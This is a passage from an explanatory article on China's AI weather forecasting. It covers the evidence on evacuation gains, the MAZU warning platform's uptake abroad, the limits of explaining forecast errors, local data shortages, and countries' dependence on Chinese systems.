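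Dolphin is a poor comparison for Weiyuan. More than a million people left their homes, many of them before the typhoon landed, but it took almost two weeks to arrive, and the authorities would probably have evacuated the coast for such a strong storm whichever models they used. Niu Zeyi said he takes pride in giving people a few more hours to leave before each typhoon. Those extra hours are plausible for storms like Bavi, but nobody has published a count of evacuations that began earlier because of an AI forecast, or an estimate of the losses that such a forecast prevented.

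Such a study is possible because the weather bureaus adopted their AI tools at different times. Researchers could compare similar storms in neighbouring districts with and without the tools. For each storm, they would need to know when the forecast first showed the danger, when the bureau issued the warning, when residents received it and when they reached safety. If only the first of these came earlier with the AI tools, the faster models would not have helped the people at risk.

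### MAZU, the warning system offered abroad

China also offers its forecasting tools to other countries through MAZU, a warning platform that the CMA launched at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025. MAZU is named after a sea goddess whom people on China's south-eastern coast have long asked for protection, and also stands for Multi-hazard, Alert, Zero-gap and Universal. The platform supports the United Nations' Early Warnings for All initiative. According to *Can AI Help the World Prepare for Extreme Weather?* (Liu, 2026), it combines satellite images and risk assessments with physics-based and AI forecasts, and its public cloud version has more than 200 products.

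Use of the platform has grown steadily:

| Date | Countries with MAZU in place | Countries using the cloud version |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5 | – |
| July 2026 | 7 | More than 40 |
| October 2026 | 8 | More than 50, on trial |
| Target | 30 | – |

The October 2025 figure comes from *Tech fuels global weather governance* (Zhao, 2025), which lists Pakistan, Ethiopia, the Solomon Islands, Mongolia and Djibouti. Liu adds Jordan and Sri Lanka, and the latest count is from Science and Technology Daily. President Xi Jinping announced the target of 30 countries within five years on 17 July 2026, and the CMA has since included it in its plans for 2026–2030, as Xinhua reported. MAZU added three countries in the year to October 2026 and would have to add about five a year to reach 30 by the end of 2030.

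The installed versions differ by country. In Pakistan, Chinese and Pakistani meteorologists developed forecasting tools together and connected the country's own radar and satellite observations. Jordan's version issues warnings in Arabic, Djibouti's serves its ports, and Mongolia's helps predict sandstorms. This work takes far longer than opening a cloud account, which probably explains why the trials outnumber the installations by more than six to one.

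Papua New Guinea used the cloud version when Tropical Cyclone Maila approached in April 2026. Forecasters there followed the storm on Chinese satellite images and had projections of its path, wind and rain from Fengqing and from the CMA's physics-based global model. The CMA also sent a report on when the storm would affect the capital, Port Moresby, and how to prepare. Ruben Wamuni, a meteorologist at the national weather service, said the AI model had accurately captured the rise and fall of the wind over the city and the intensity of the heaviest rain.

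Wamuni used the model but didn't help develop it, so his judgement is more valuable than an announcement from the CMA. Still, it concerns only one city in one storm, and Liu gives no measurements to compare with the forecast. Wamuni also praised the help with compiling information, assessing impacts and writing reports. This may be the larger benefit for a small weather service, since forecasters who spend less time on paperwork have more time to call the districts in danger.

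### Unexplained errors, local data and dependence

Critics of AI forecasting object that nobody can trace and explain its errors. Eco-Business' *The part Chinese AI could play in predicting extreme weather* makes this point and calls for more data and testing. 界面新闻 reported in December 2026 that Chinese experts agree the "black box" problem remains unsolved. With a physics-based model, a meteorologist can often trace a wrong typhoon track back to a high-pressure system that was too weak, and from there to a missing observation or a poor formula for clouds. With a neural network, the search soon ends in millions of parameters with no individual meaning. No one has explained in this way why two AI models wrongly forecast that Dolphin would move towards Korea, so forecasters can't tell when the same mistake will happen again.

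Xinhua presents FuXi-CNOPs, the ensemble that searches for fast-growing errors, as a way to explain AI forecast errors. It explains some of them by showing where a small error in the starting state would most change a typhoon's predicted path, but it can't show why the network responds wrongly to a correct starting state. A more practical answer is to keep a complete record of each model's forecasts and errors. If forecasters know, for example, that a model misses one in three sharp turns, they can allow for that without knowing the cause.

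Pan Jinjun, the CMA's chief engineer, accepts much of the criticism. He told reporters that examples of extreme weather are scarce and that the models must become more reliable before weather services can fully trust them. His view is more cautious than much of the publicity for Chinese AI models, and it is consistent with the tests on record-breaking weather.

A second concern is whether national tools suit local conditions. Bland argues in *China's extreme weather AI tools can help countries adapt* that the central government's approach often overlooks the different risks that provinces and cities face, and that its adaptation strategy has no clear plan for coordinating national and local work. She considers local tools such as Beijing's Lingxi a promising change. The CMA's plans for shared development and common data standards respond to this criticism but have not yet been carried out.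 The experts whom 界面新闻 cites want more data sharing, but only as far as data security allows.

The shortage of data is worse abroad. A country with few radars and rain gauges has little data for training a model or checking its forecasts. In July 2026 the CMA announced a joint laboratory with Thailand, with one director from each country, that will work on adapting models to places with few recorded disasters, according to People's Daily. If that succeeds, it would help many of the countries MAZU is meant for.

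Dependence is the hardest of these problems to solve. During a storm, a weather service that relies on MAZU's cloud needs Chinese satellites, Chinese models and a working connection to computers abroad. CMA director Chen Zhenlin says the system helps bridge the technology divide. For a country with almost no forecasting capacity of its own, depending on MAZU is surely better than having no warning. But China is careful to avoid such dependence itself, and its forecasting strategy for 2035 aims for a system under its own control.

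The CMA's main response so far has been to give away some of the software. In July 2026 it released the full weights of Fenghe, a weather language model with about 100 billion parameters, which anyone can now run and adapt. Its international version answers questions in Chinese and English within MAZU. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up about 200 gigabytes, more than a single ordinary AI chip can hold, so a small weather service may use the cloud version anyway. Fenghe explains forecasts and doesn't replace the models that make them.

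A country could reduce its dependence further by running a forecast model itself. Public versions of several AI weather models need only one GPU, and the country's weather service could compare their output with MAZU's. The service would still have to get the starting state for its forecasts from China, ECMWF or another large centre, because no small country can observe the whole atmosphere alone.
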